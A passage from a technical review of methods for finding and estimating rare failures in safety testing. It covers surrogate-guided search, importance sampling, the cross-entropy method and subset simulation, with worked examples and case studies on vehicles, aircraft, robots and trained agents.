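|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the known failure | 0.94 | 0.02 | **0.004** | −0.20 | 12 | 0.000 |
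| Probable new failure region | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | −0.002 | 2.0 | 0.019 |
| Probably safe, but uncertain | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00006 | **0.094** | 1.3 | **0.110** |
| Almost exactly on a known edge | 0.701 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.003 | **0.5** | 0.002 |

U selects the last candidate, although the surrogate's uncertainty about its score is only a few thousandths. This is why Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues put a minimum of ε in their formula, which is otherwise 1/U. With ε = 0.05, their rule selects the third candidate. None of the three edge-finding rules selects the candidate in the probable new failure region. That candidate has a U of 2.0, which already meets the AK-MCS stopping rule, so AK-MCS would count it as failing without testing it. That is acceptable for estimating a probability, but an engineer who has to fix the fault would want to observe the failure.

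Straddle, U and EFF score a candidate by the uncertainty at that point alone, while *stepwise uncertainty reduction* estimates how much a test there would reduce uncertainty about the whole failure region. A candidate in the middle of a large undecided area can therefore score higher than a more uncertain one that would reveal little about its surroundings. This takes more computing time, because scoring each candidate means working out how its result would change the predictions everywhere else. With 10,000 candidates and the same 10,000 points to predict, choosing one test takes 100 million updated predictions.

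Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 combinations of surrogate, sampling method, selection rule and stopping rule on 20 problems, with up to 100 settings and failure probabilities from about 3 in 100 down to about 1 in 10 million. For a problem with two settings, each combination could use at most 130 tests. U did better than EFF overall, and EFF became considerably worse on problems with 20 or more settings. The ranking by speed alone was less clear, and the combination that most reliably needed few tests used EFF. The benchmark didn't include stepwise uncertainty reduction, so it can't show whether that method's extra computation is worthwhile.

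The choice of surrogate mattered too. An ordinary Gaussian process did poorly on the problems with many settings, and the best results came from one that varies around a fitted polynomial instead of a constant. Moustapha and colleagues entered their best combination in a 2019 challenge in which nine research groups tested functions they could not see. Their entry was the most accurate and efficient on 24 of the 27 problems.

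These results look better partly because the benchmark measured errors in β instead of in the failure probability. In the ranking by number of tests, any β within 5% of the true value was acceptable. A true β of 4 corresponds to a failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000. Estimates of 3.8 and 4.2 would both be accepted, but they correspond to 7.2 and 1.3 in 100,000, so an acceptable answer could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

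### When the harm score jumps

All of these methods model the harm score as a continuous function, but many systems change abruptly. A car's planner might switch from braking to swerving when the gap to the next car drops by a few centimeters. If the harm score then jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, no configuration scores exactly 0.7, so the search has no level set to find, even though the failure region still has a definite edge. Betti and colleagues add that a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel tends to blur the jump into a slope, which puts the edge in the wrong place.

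The change from pass to fail is easy to locate when only one setting varies and it happens only once. Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, start from bisection, which tests the midpoint between a known pass and a known failure and keeps the half that must contain the change. If the change lies at a glide angle between 1 and 7 degrees, ten tests would locate it to within 0.006 degrees. The paper also maps the edges of some two-dimensional regions with a series of one-dimensional searches.

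When there are more settings, Betti and colleagues ignore the size of the score and use only whether each test passed or failed. They train a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a dividing surface between the two groups. Testing the points nearest the surface is a standard way to improve it, but the tests often cluster on the same stretch. Their method simulates particles sliding along the estimated surface, collects about 2,000 positions, and tests a few that are far from one another and from earlier tests.

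They compared the new method with straddle on simulations that have abrupt changes. In one, a disk rolls over ground with two dips, and the question is which dip it stops in. The settings are its launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. Straddle did well at first but didn't reach an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 tests. F1 combines missed failures and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. In a simulation of a genetic switch with four settings, no Gaussian-process method reached 0.95 in any run. Only the new method reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of runs.

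Ignoring the size of the score also discards the information in near misses. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian-process methods could be more efficient on smooth problems, so a tester should first check whether the score jumps. Their method also depends on the initial tests, because it refines the edges of regions those tests have already found, and they see no obvious reason why it would discover a separate region.

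## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated?

AK-MCS needs a huge pool of configurations when failures are rare, because it draws them from the operating distribution p(x) and almost none fail. *Importance sampling* instead draws from a *proposal distribution* q(x) that produces failures more often. It then counts each failure as less than one, to correct for how much more often q produces it than p does.

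### Weighting the failures

The tester draws n configurations from q, tests each one, and gives every failure the *importance weight* p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of tests:

estimate = (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≥ t] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The term 1[h(xᵢ) ≥ t] equals 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If q produces a configuration 1,000 times as often as real use does, a failure with that configuration counts as a thousandth of a failure.

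The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is exactly the failure probability p. To see why, take the average result of a single test, where q cancels:

∫ 1[h(x) ≥ t] · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx = ∫ 1[h(x) ≥ t] · p(x) dx = p

This works only if q(x) is above zero at every failing configuration that can occur in real use, as Delecki and colleagues state. If q cannot produce some of the failures, the estimate leaves out their probability.

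An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one run. Its variance is

variance = (1/n) · ( ∫ 1[h(x) ≥ t] · p(x)²/q(x) dx − p² )

The integral is large when q rarely produces a failure that is fairly common under p. Most runs then miss that failure and underestimate the failure probability, while the occasional run that includes it gives it a huge weight and greatly overestimates the probability. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) warn that a poor choice of q can make the variance higher than that of random testing.

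The ideal proposal is the operating distribution restricted to failures, so q(x) = p(x)/p wherever the system fails and zero everywhere else, where p is the failure probability. The system then fails every test, and every weight is p(x) ÷ (p(x)/p) = p, so a single test gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because writing it down requires knowing p and everywhere the system fails, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

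### Failure above four standard deviations

Suppose a system has one setting, Z, which follows a standard normal distribution in real use, and the system fails whenever Z exceeds 4. The failure probability is Φ(−4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Random testing would need about 3.2 million tests to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

Now let q be a normal distribution centered at 4, also with standard deviation 1. Half of the tests fail. The importance weight is the ratio of two bell curves:

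p(z)/q(z) = exp(−z²/2) / exp(−(z−4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4z)

A failure at z = 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and one at z = 5 has a weight of only 0.000006. In the variance formula, p(z)²/q(z) turns out to be e¹⁶ times a bell curve centered at −4. The area under that curve beyond z = 4 is Φ(−8), so the integral is

e¹⁶ · Φ(−8) = 8.89 × 10⁶ × 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

Subtracting p² = 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ leaves 4.52 × 10⁻⁹, which is 4.51 times p². The relative error after n tests is therefore √(4.51/n). It falls to 10% at about 450 tests, 7,000 times fewer than random testing needs.

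The same calculation for other proposals gives the following results.

| Proposal | Share of tests that fail | Tests needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Center 0, standard deviation 1 (random testing) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| Center 0, standard deviation 3 | 9% | 4,100 |
| Center 4, standard deviation 1 | 50% | 450 |
| Center 8, standard deviation 1 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |
| Ideal proposal | 100% | 1 |

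When the proposal is centered at 8, nearly every test fails, but the tester still needs over a million tests because most of the failure probability lies just above 4, where this proposal almost never produces samples. A high failure rate in testing is therefore not evidence that the estimate is good.

The tester can use the proposal with a standard deviation of 3 without knowing where the failures are, but it works badly when there are many settings. Each extra setting that has no effect on failure multiplies the integral by about 2.2 if the tester widens it threefold as well. With ten settings, nine of them irrelevant, the tester would need 4.7 million tests, which is more than random testing needs. Delecki and colleagues observe that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of settings. This is a serious problem for testing vehicles, because a disturbance that changes throughout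 a drive adds a setting at every time step.

Importance weights also require a formula for p(x). If the tester knows p(x) only up to a constant factor, dividing by the total weight of all the tests instead of by n cancels the constant. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) gives this self-normalized version, which has a small bias that shrinks as the number of tests grows. The distribution of prompts has no such formula, so estimators for language models need another approach.

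### Learning the proposal with the cross-entropy method

The tester could center the proposal at 4 because the example specified where the failures begin. The *cross-entropy method* instead learns a proposal from test results. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable center, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. The closest member is the one with the smallest cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(x) over failures as they occur in real use. For normal distributions of fixed width, the best center is the average position of the failures, with each failure weighted by its importance weight.

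Delecki and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the tester needs failures in order to fit the proposal that is supposed to find them. The usual way out is to start with a lower threshold and raise it in stages:

1. Draw a batch of configurations from the current proposal, which at first is p(x), and test them.
2. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the worst 10% of the batch reach. If that score is above t, use t.
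3. Fit a new proposal to the configurations at or above the temporary threshold, weighting each by p(x)/q(x).
4. If the temporary threshold was below t, go back to step 1.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

In the example, the worst 10% of the first batch have Z above 1.28 and average 1.76. The second batch is centered at 1.76 and raises the threshold to 3.04 and the center to 3.32. In the third batch, more than 10% of the tests are real failures, so the threshold becomes 4 and the center moves to 4.23. With 1,000 tests per batch, learning the proposal takes 3,000 tests, and the final estimate takes about 450 more.

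Fitting the proposal's width too would be a mistake here unless the width is given a minimum. Failures cluster just above 4, so the fitted standard deviation would be only 0.22. The proposal would then fall off so much faster than p that the integral in the variance formula would be infinite. Most runs would still look fine, with no sign that one distant failure could have an enormous weight.

The method needs a graded harm score, because a pass/fail score can't identify the worst 10% of a batch in which everything passes. It doesn't need the score's slope. Some versions replace the temporary threshold with a smooth curve, so that near misses count a little and far misses hardly at all. Delecki and colleagues use an S-shaped logistic curve. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) uses Φ(−g(x)/σ), where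 g is the limit-state function, and reduces σ each round until the curve is nearly a step. It chooses each σ so that the importance weights vary by a set amount, which stops the proposal from moving too far at once.

### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* also raises the threshold in stages, but without fitting a proposal distribution. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate the risk of failure for tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) introduces the idea with coin flips. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, which would be hard to measure by repeating the whole sequence. But it is the product of twenty probabilities of one half, each of which is easy to measure.

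For a harm score, the factors come from a rising series of thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < t:

p = P(h ≥ t₁) · P(h ≥ t₂, given h ≥ t₁) · … · P(h ≥ t, given h ≥ the threshold before it)

If each factor is 0.1, six of them make one in a million. Measuring a probability of 0.1 to within 10% takes 900 independent tests, compared with 100 million for measuring one in a million directly. With 1,000 configurations per stage, Zuev's procedure is:

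1. Draw 1,000 configurations from p(x) and test them.
2. Set t₁ so that exactly 100 of them score above it.
3. Start a chain from each of those 100. At each step, propose a small random change to every setting, and accept or refuse each change according to how probable the old and new values are under p(x). Test the result. If its score is below t₁, discard it and count the previous configuration again.
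4. After nine steps per chain there are 1,000 configurations, distributed as p(x) would be if scores below t₁ never occurred. Set t₂ so that 100 of these score above it, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 are real failures. The estimate is 0.1 multiplied by itself once for each temporary threshold, times the share of the last 1,000 that fail.

Each stage after the first requires 900 new tests, so estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure takes about 5,500 tests in total. Zuev applied the procedure to a function of two settings with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. It used 9,100 tests and gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is 58% too high, but the same number of random tests would almost certainly have found no failures, giving an estimate of zero.

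Each stage adds error to the estimate. If the 1,000 configurations in each stage were independent, the estimate for a one-in-a-million failure would have a relative error of about 23%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 30,000 tests. A one-in-a-billion failure would take about 66,000 tests for the same accuracy, so making the failure a thousand times rarer only slightly more than doubles the number of tests. In practice, the method needs more tests than this because neighboring configurations in a chain resemble each other. Very small steps produce near-copies, while very large ones mostly land below the threshold and get discarded. Zuev recommends a step size that keeps between 30% and 50% of the tested configurations above the threshold.

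For the simple case of Z above 4, subset simulation would need at least 18,000 tests for a 10% error, about five times as many as the cross-entropy method. Subset simulation is more useful for problems with many settings, where a good proposal is hard to fit. Zuev tried it on a function with 1,000 settings, and it remained accurate for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵, while random testing with the same number of tests did not.

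Like the cross-entropy method, it needs a harm score that ranks the safe configurations by how close they are to failing. If 1,000 random tests of the runway detector are scored only as six misses and 994 detections, no threshold separates the worst 100. The score must also rise as configurations get closer to a failure region, or the chains can miss that region. Helal and Elvira note that too few configurations per stage can make the estimate badly wrong. Their method keeps the rising thresholds but replaces the chains with a set of proposals, updated by cross-entropy, and reuses the results from every stage.

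### Counting failures on the surrogate

All the test counts so far are for the real system. At one hour per test, even the best case of 450 tests would take 19 days. A surrogate can reduce this, but how much depends on whether it replaces the real tests or only helps choose them.

The option that takes the least computation is to count failures on the surrogate alone, as AK-MCS does. Millions of surrogate predictions take very little computation, so the random error practically disappears, but the surrogate's mistakes remain. In the one-setting example, if the surrogate puts the edge of the failure region at 4.1 instead of 4, the estimate settles at Φ(−4.1) = 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, which is 35% too low, however many predictions are made. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) notes that an estimate from a surrogate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, even when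 the search has fitted the surrogate closely to the real function.

Gao and Karniadakis show that this can work well, but that the results depend greatly on which configurations are tested. They used a neural network as the surrogate and, in each round, tested configurations that were close to the estimated edge of the failure region and different from one another. One of their problems has two settings, four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives averages over 50 runs, except for random testing, which they ran once as a reference.

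| Method | Real tests | Error of the average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 billion | reference | not given |
| Learned proposal, real tests only | 11,000 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Surrogate, tests chosen near the edge | 190 | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Surrogate, tests chosen at random | 210 | 39% | 24% |

The figure of 190 tests is slightly low because it spreads the first 32 tests across all 50 runs. A single run would take about 220. Gao and Karniadakis gave the method a bigger advantage by building the proposal from four components, because they knew there were four failure regions. A tester wouldn't know that about an unfamiliar system.

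### Testing the real system where the surrogate points

The alternative is to use the surrogate only to build q, then draw configurations from q and test the real system at each one. If the surrogate misplaces the edge of the failure region, sampling from q is less efficient, but the weights are still correct because they depend only on p and q. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every possible failure has a nonzero chance of being drawn from q. For robots and vehicles, DNV likewise recommends finding the likely failure region with a surrogate, concentrating the tests there, and then certifying the failure probability statistically.

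This method requires a second batch of real tests, typically hundreds, on top of those used to fit the surrogate. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) also points out that there is no clear rule for dividing a budget between the two batches, and that the final estimate doesn't use the first batch, which may have been expensive.

Renganathan and Booth propose an estimate that uses both the surrogate and real tests:

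estimate = (failure probability according to the surrogate) + (average of [real result − surrogate's prediction] × importance weight)

Both results are 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The first term uses a very large number of surrogate predictions, which require no real tests. The second term uses real tests and is nonzero only where the surrogate is wrong. In the example with the edge at 4.1, the first term is 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ and the second averages 1.10 × 10⁻⁵, and together they give the correct total. A tester who draws from the normal distribution centered at 4 would need about 300 real tests for a 10% error, instead of 450. The whole correction would come from the roughly 12 tests that fall between 4 and 4.1, where the surrogate is wrong.

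The correction has to come from tests the surrogate wasn't trained on. A Gaussian process fitted without noise reproduces every result in its training data, so the correction at those configurations is zero. Renganathan and Booth reuse their training tests for the correction, so at most the five tests in the newest batch can reveal an error. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes the surrogate is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover this reuse. A tester who needs a guarantee of unbiasedness should reserve a fresh batch of tests for the correction.

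Renganathan and Booth still got good results. For a rotating shaft with five uncertain settings and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, their estimate was close after fewer than 100 tests. Random testing would need about 21 million tests for a 10% error. The correction could contribute little, so the accuracy probably came from the surrogate, which only had to learn smooth functions of at most five settings. They list problems with many settings, sudden jumps or discrete choices as cases their method doesn't handle well.

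### Searching for the most reliable design

Estimating one failure probability is hard, and an engineer choosing between designs has to compare many. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026) combines Bayesian optimization with importance sampling to find the design with the lowest failure probability, when that probability is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. A memory chip, for example, contains millions of cells, and each has to be that reliable for the whole chip to work, even though manufacturing never reproduces the design exactly. For a robot, the design could be the settings of its controller, and the random variation could be sensor noise.

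Each test measures one design under one variation. A Gaussian process fitted to the results predicts the failure probability of any design, averaged over the possible variations. When the failure probability is 10⁻⁷, calculating that average by random sampling would take about a billion predictions for every design the search considers. Buckingham and colleagues instead draw the variations from a normal distribution three times as wide as the real one and weight the results to correct for the extra width, so they need only 64 evenly spread draws while choosing each test.

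The method can use either of two acquisition functions. The first, a form of Thompson sampling, draws a function at random, finds the most reliable design under that function, then tests a variation of the design that is both fairly probable and hard to classify as safe or failing. The second, called *knowledge gradient*, picks the test with the largest estimated average improvement in the predicted reliability of the best design. Both use the logarithm of the failure probability, so a drop from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ counts as much as one from 10⁻² to 10⁻³.

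This concentrates the tests on the parts of the failure edge near promising designs. Older methods, including one based on the expected feasibility function, spread their tests along the whole edge. On 12 artificial problems with 2 to 16 settings, the better version of knowledge gradient was best or joint best on 10. This version needs up to about 40 seconds on a graphics processor to choose each test, which is negligible if a test takes an hour. Thompson sampling needs only a few seconds, but it made no progress on a ten-setting problem with 1,024 separate low points.

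During the search, these failure probabilities are surrogate-only estimates, so they are biased. Buckingham and colleagues checked the recommended designs with about a million importance-sampled tests on the true function. They could run that many only because their test functions are formulas that a computer evaluates almost instantly. An engineer with a real chip or robot would have to confirm the chosen design with far fewer tests. The threefold widening would then be a poor proposal for a problem with many settings, for the reason given earlier. Buckingham and colleagues suggest learning the proposal during the search as a next step.

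## What have these searches found in vehicles, aircraft and robots?

When researchers test a search on a formula, they can check the result against the known answer. They rarely know the answer for a real detector or driving system, so most case studies compare the search with random testing instead. How good the search looks then depends partly on how they ran the random tests.

### Three rules for testing the runway detector

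Moss and colleagues call their method *Bayesian safety validation*. In each round, it refits the Gaussian process and picks three tests, each by a different rule. Let f(x) be the Gaussian process's predicted probability that configuration x fails, σ(x) the uncertainty in that prediction, j the round number and α a constant set by the tester.

- *Exploration* tests the configuration with the highest σ(x) · p(x)^(1/αj).
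- *Boundary refinement* tests the configuration with the highest [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · p(x)^(1/αj). The product f(1 − f) is largest where f is 0.5, which is the predicted edge of a failure region.
- *Failure sampling* draws a configuration at random from the operating distribution, restricted to places where f(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5. This approximates the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling.

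The exponent shrinks with each round, so the search favors probable configurations early on and weights all configurations almost equally later. With α = 1, a configuration 1,000 times as probable as another gets 1,000 times the weight in the first round, twice the weight in the tenth, and 1.07 times the weight in the hundredth.

The search found 571 failures in 999 tests, compared with about six expected from random testing. The failures lay in several separate regions. The surrogate then predicted pass or fail for a grid of 250,000 combinations of angle and distance. Adding up the probabilities that each predicted failure would occur in operation gave the estimated failure probability of 0.0058.

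That estimate comes from the surrogate alone. It stopped changing after a little over 400 tests, but it would also have done so if the surrogate had missed a failure region. Moss and colleagues had no true failure map to compare it with, although they could probably have run the 17,000 or so random simulations needed to check it directly.

The assumed operating distribution could matter more than any of this. Doubling the standard deviation of the glide angles to one degree would make approaches steeper than 5 degrees about 700 times as common, so any failures there would be weighted about 700 times as heavily.

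The problem is also unusually small because it has only two settings. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day and weather, but with four settings, a grid with 500 values per setting would need 62.5 billion predictions.

They did know the right answer for their artificial test problems. In one, the system fails inside two separate squares, one less likely to occur than the other. The table shows the results of switching off some of the rules, averaged over five runs of 90 tests each. The last column gives p(x) for the most probable failure found.

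| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Relative error of the estimate | Most probable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 0.044 | 0.0003 |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.94 | 0.0003 |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.22 | 0.0019 |
| Exploration and refinement | 19% | 0.18 | 0.0021 |
| Refinement and sampling | 44% | 0.25 | 0.0020 |
| Exploration and sampling | 32% | 0.10 | 0.0017 |
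| All three | 30% | 0.036 | 0.0024 |

Boundary refinement alone got the probability almost completely wrong because it tends to concentrate on one region. Exploration alone estimated the probability nearly as well as all three rules together, and with only five runs the difference between 0.044 and 0.036 could easily be due to chance. The case for using all three is that they found seven times as many failures as exploration alone, including one about eight times as probable.

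With 999 tests on the same two squares, the full method had an error of 0.7%. Fitting the same surrogate to tests spread out in advance gave errors of 17% to 27%. But on a problem with three smooth failure regions, a regular grid had an error of 0.3%, against 0.1% for the full method, so choosing tests adaptively helped little.

### A language model chooses the weather

Many test conditions are described in words instead of numbers. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) tested AirTrack, which spots other aircraft in camera images. They described each scene by time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather, which gave 1,440 combinations. They used GPT-4o to generate the images.

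A language model uses the results so far to propose the next combination to test. A separate Gaussian process for each category learns which words are associated with failure, using numerical representations that place related words close together. On a fixed fraction of steps, such as 10%, the search instead tests the combination with the highest predicted chance of failure.

Martin and colleagues tested when this helps by training classifiers on handwritten digits in ten colors, leaving out either every 7, every cyan digit, or ten digit-color pairs chosen at random. Each classifier therefore had ten gaps among 100 combinations, and random search without repeats would need about 92 tests on average to find them all. The language model did much better when the gaps shared a digit or a color than when they were scattered, because it could guess the pattern.

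On AirTrack, the search found failures faster when the Gaussian process overruled the language model than when random choices did, and it found many more than when nothing overruled the model. Martin and colleagues plot these comparisons as curves and give no overall speedup. They also warn that the search can miss failures unconnected to the pattern it is following.

A tester could probably run all 1,440 combinations, which would show what the search had missed. Fitting each category separately makes it hard to learn about a failure that needs two conditions together, such as fog at twilight. The generated images, rather than the detector, may have caused some of the failures.

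### Waymo's recorded drives

Waymo, the driverless-car company, has a different starting point, because its cars have recorded a huge number of real situations. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues used 44,911 recorded stretches of driving in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. Each stretch had 32 *rollouts*, which are simulations of what happens next with the driving software in control.

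They measured the shortest time-to-collision in each rollout, then took the 25th percentile of the 32 values for each stretch. Lower values are worse, so the harm score is this percentile with its sign reversed. They set the threshold so that 1% of the stretches, about 449, counted as near-accidents. A neural network condensed the opening scene of each stretch into 12 numbers, which were the inputs to the Gaussian process.

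A full evaluation uses all 32 rollouts. A smaller one uses only five, which makes its score noisier. The surrogate treats the five-rollout score as the full score plus an error, and models that error with its own Gaussian process. To choose a test, the method considers both kinds of evaluation for every stretch. It calculates how much each option should reduce the average of P(1 − P) over all the stretches, where P is the predicted chance of a near-accident, and picks the option with the largest expected reduction per rollout.

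The search used the equivalent of 50 full evaluations, the first 20 on randomly chosen stretches. The fitted surrogate then scored every stretch, and Sinha and colleagues drew about 2,250 for full evaluation, favoring those with a high P. They used importance weights to correct the estimated rate for this bias. The relative errors in the table are the square roots of the relative variances they report.

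| Method | Near-accidents found | Relative error of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 4.8% | 37% |
| Importance sampling with an older model of difficulty | 5.1% | 23% |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 21% |
| Surrogate, random tests, full evaluations only | 37% | 24% |
| Surrogate, chosen tests, full evaluations only | 39% | 10% |
| Surrogate, random tests, both prices | 46% | 12% |
| Surrogate, chosen tests, both prices (Waymo's method) | 51% | 9% |

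Sinha and colleagues report finding ten times as many issues as either the random or the importance-sampling baseline, with variances 15 and 6 times smaller, respectively. Most of the gain in discovery comes from the surrogate rather than the choice of tests. A surrogate fitted to randomly chosen stretches found 46% of the near-accidents, and the acquisition function added only five percentage points. The 12-number description of each scene probably explains much of the surrogate's success, since it allows useful predictions about 44,911 stretches from about 50 evaluations. The choice of tests mattered more for estimating the rate, especially when only full evaluations were available.

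The fifteenfold figure is also too high. The standard formula for random testing gives a relative error of 21% for 2,250 tests when 1% of them fail on average, not 37%. For their random baseline, Sinha and colleagues gave the stretches random scores and sampled by those, which apparently added variance that plain random testing doesn't have. Their method's variance would still be about five times smaller than that of plain random testing.

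Using recorded drives avoids the need to specify an operating distribution, because every stretch counts equally. But the search can only find dangerous situations that resemble something a Waymo car has already encountered.

### Disturbances at every moment

A drive can go wrong at any moment after it starts. Delecki and colleagues tested systems that face a new disturbance at every time step, such as a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's pace. Their model of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 settings, which is far too many for an ordinary proposal distribution.

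They trained a small neural network to set the proposal distribution based on the current state of the simulation. For example, given the aircraft's altitude, angles and speeds, the network outputs a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The same network is used at every step, so it learns one rule for choosing harmful disturbances instead of 1,200 separate settings. The importance weight for a whole run is the product of the weights at each step.

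They compared this with random testing and a cross-entropy method that ignores the state. The table gives the average relative error over ten trials, each with 50,000 simulations. The reference values came from 10 million random simulations per system.

| System | Settings | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random testing | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
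| Car at a crosswalk | 500 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

A fourth method, based on reinforcement learning, had errors between 41% and 94%. This comparison can't reliably measure errors much smaller than the pendulum's 6%, because only about 196 of the 10 million random runs failed, so the failure rate estimated from them has a 7% error.

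The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were about half the true value.

The learned disturbances can also help an engineer improve the controller. In the F-16 model, the network increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the maneuver until it was too late. A designer could make the controller less dependent on that reading. The aircraft collision test is less complete because it assumes that the system detects the other aircraft perfectly.

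### Learning from weaker agents

All four of those systems have a graded harm score. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied a harder case, a simulated humanoid that was scored only on whether it fell over. The typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 attempts. Using its own falls to learn when it falls would have taken more attempts than the 300,000 used to train it.

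They solved this by using failures recorded during training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting pose and the stage of training. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew many random starting poses, tested the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent fell.

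Finding a fall took a median of 33 attempts, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. Finding a wall collision by a simulated racing car took 5 attempts instead of about 1,000. The reduction in time was smaller because the network needed training. Finding a fall took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes of training, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

They also estimated how often each agent fails. When an outcome is partly random, the best proposal is proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the chance of failure from starting condition x. A start that fails 1% of the time is tested a tenth as often as an equally common one that always fails, whereas a proposal proportional to p(x)f(x) would test it a hundredth as often. To sample from the best proposal, they drew starts from p(x) and kept each one with probability √f(x). This requires only samples from p(x), not a formula for it.

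Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These reductions, by factors of 34 and 14, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways similar to how the finished agent fails. If training introduces a new weakness, the network may give low scores to the starts that trigger it, and the search will seldom test them. A simpler method, which replays the exact starts that caused failures in training, has a similar limitation. It found no failures for one of the five humanoids, although random testing showed that the agent could still fall.

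### Few settings, a simulator and a graded score

All of these studies used simulations or images generated for the purpose, which made thousands of tests practical and let the researchers set the conditions exactly. Running 50,000 F-16 tests to fit a proposal distribution, for example, would not have been feasible with real aircraft.

Most of the searches also had few settings, or a way to reduce them. The runway detector had two, AutoODD had five categories, and Waymo condensed each scene to 12 numbers. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) used 1,280 numbers to describe the wind around a swarm of drones, but its simulator could calculate how a small change in each number would affect the outcome. Estimating those effects by black-box testing, changing one number at a time, would take more than a thousand extra simulations at every step.

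The graded score was useful but not essential. Moss and colleagues could use a pass/fail score because they had only two settings and the failures weren't very rare. The DeepMind researchers also used one, even though their failures were very rare, because they could learn from many recorded falls by weaker agents. None of these studies shows how to test a system that has many settings, rare failures, a pass/fail score and no weaker version to learn from.

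### When the simulator is wrong

Even a perfect estimate from a simulator is only the probability of failure in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and the real world as many separate gaps, one for each physical process that the simulator gets wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *false confidence*, where a simulator that is too easy hides real failures, from *false alarms*, where a simulator that is wrong in other ways produces failures that never happen on the road.

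False alarms are a particular risk for a directed search. Random testing runs into a simulator error only as often as the conditions that trigger it occur, but a search for high harm scores will keep returning to an error that produces them. Testers can catch false alarms by repeating the failures on the real system, if that is safe. False confidence is harder to catch because testers have little reason to repeat a test that passed.

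*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested disturbances in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulator predicted only 67% of the disturbances that made the real robot leave its permitted area, and 28 disturbances that looked harmless in simulation caused real failures. If the disturbances the simulator missed accounted for a third of the real failure probability, an estimate accurate to 10% in the simulator could still be far too low for the real robot.

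Evidence of this kind is scarce for cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap in automated driving, and 76% of them tried to reduce it. Only 61 measured more than one kind of difference, such as differences in both sensor data and the car's behavior. Those measurements don't establish which differences change a test from pass to fail.

One response is to use the simulator to choose tests for the real system. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) fit a surrogate to a limited number of tests on the target system and adjust its predictions using many simulations of similar conditions. The adjustment is larger where the simulation results vary with the surrogate's predictions, and is zero where the two are unrelated. The method also favors conditions far from those already tested.

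The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other active-learning methods across four tasks, including driving and a walking robot. But in two of the tasks, the "real" system was a simulation, so those results show only that the method can correct one simulator using another.

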